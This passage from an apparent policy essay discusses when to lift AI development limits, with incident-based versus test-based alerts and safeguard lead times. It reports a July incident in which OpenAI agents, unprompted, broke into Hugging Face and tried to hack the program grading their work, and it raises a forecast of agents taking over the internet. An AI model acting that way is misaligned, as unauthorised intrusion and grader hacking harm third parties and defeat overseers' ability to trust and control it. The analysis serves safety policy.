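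The condition for lifting a limit needs as much care as the limit itself. A condition such as "until oversight improves" is no easier to test than a threshold such as "substantially helps a novice". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a start, with figures for how well the company oversees its agents, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how it divides its compute.

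So far companies have mostly made voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without effective human control.

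### Acting on incidents and direct tests

Given the record of missed forecasts, some people might prefer to rely on direct tests or incidents instead. The alert level for one 40-hour threshold ranged from 33 minutes to 7 hours depending on the assumed pace of progress, while a direct test requires no assumption about pace. Incidents can reveal a capability without a test, and they show what models do as well as what they can do.

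Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that two things had convinced him of the need to slow down. These were faster progress since about the summer and the July attack in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. A hacking test could have shown that the agents had the skill, but not that they would use it this way.

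Amodei's argument depends on a forecast. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so on its own it might justify only better containment at OpenAI. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This forecast, which extrapolates from the pace of progress, makes a minor incident a reason for the whole industry to slow down. If safeguards and testing take nine months, the forecast is also a reason to start immediately.

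Acting on incidents works best where small harms come before large ones, as they usually do in cyber security. With a biological weapon, the first incident could be catastrophic. Fast reporting makes it easier to act on incidents in time. According to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*, a law firm's summary, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

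Direct tests give earlier warning than incidents, and evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could run them before a release. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators this access. Evaluators would still need to use judgement. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

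A developer can rely on direct tests if it can switch on its safeguards as soon as a test fails to rule out the danger. It can do this with classifiers once it has built them. Other safeguards take much longer. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation, and protecting a model's weights from the best-funded attackers would take years of concerted effort. If a safeguard takes two years to prepare, the danger threshold is a 40-hour time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the alert level would be about six minutes. OpenAI's o1 was already past that level in 2024, with a horizon of 39 minutes.
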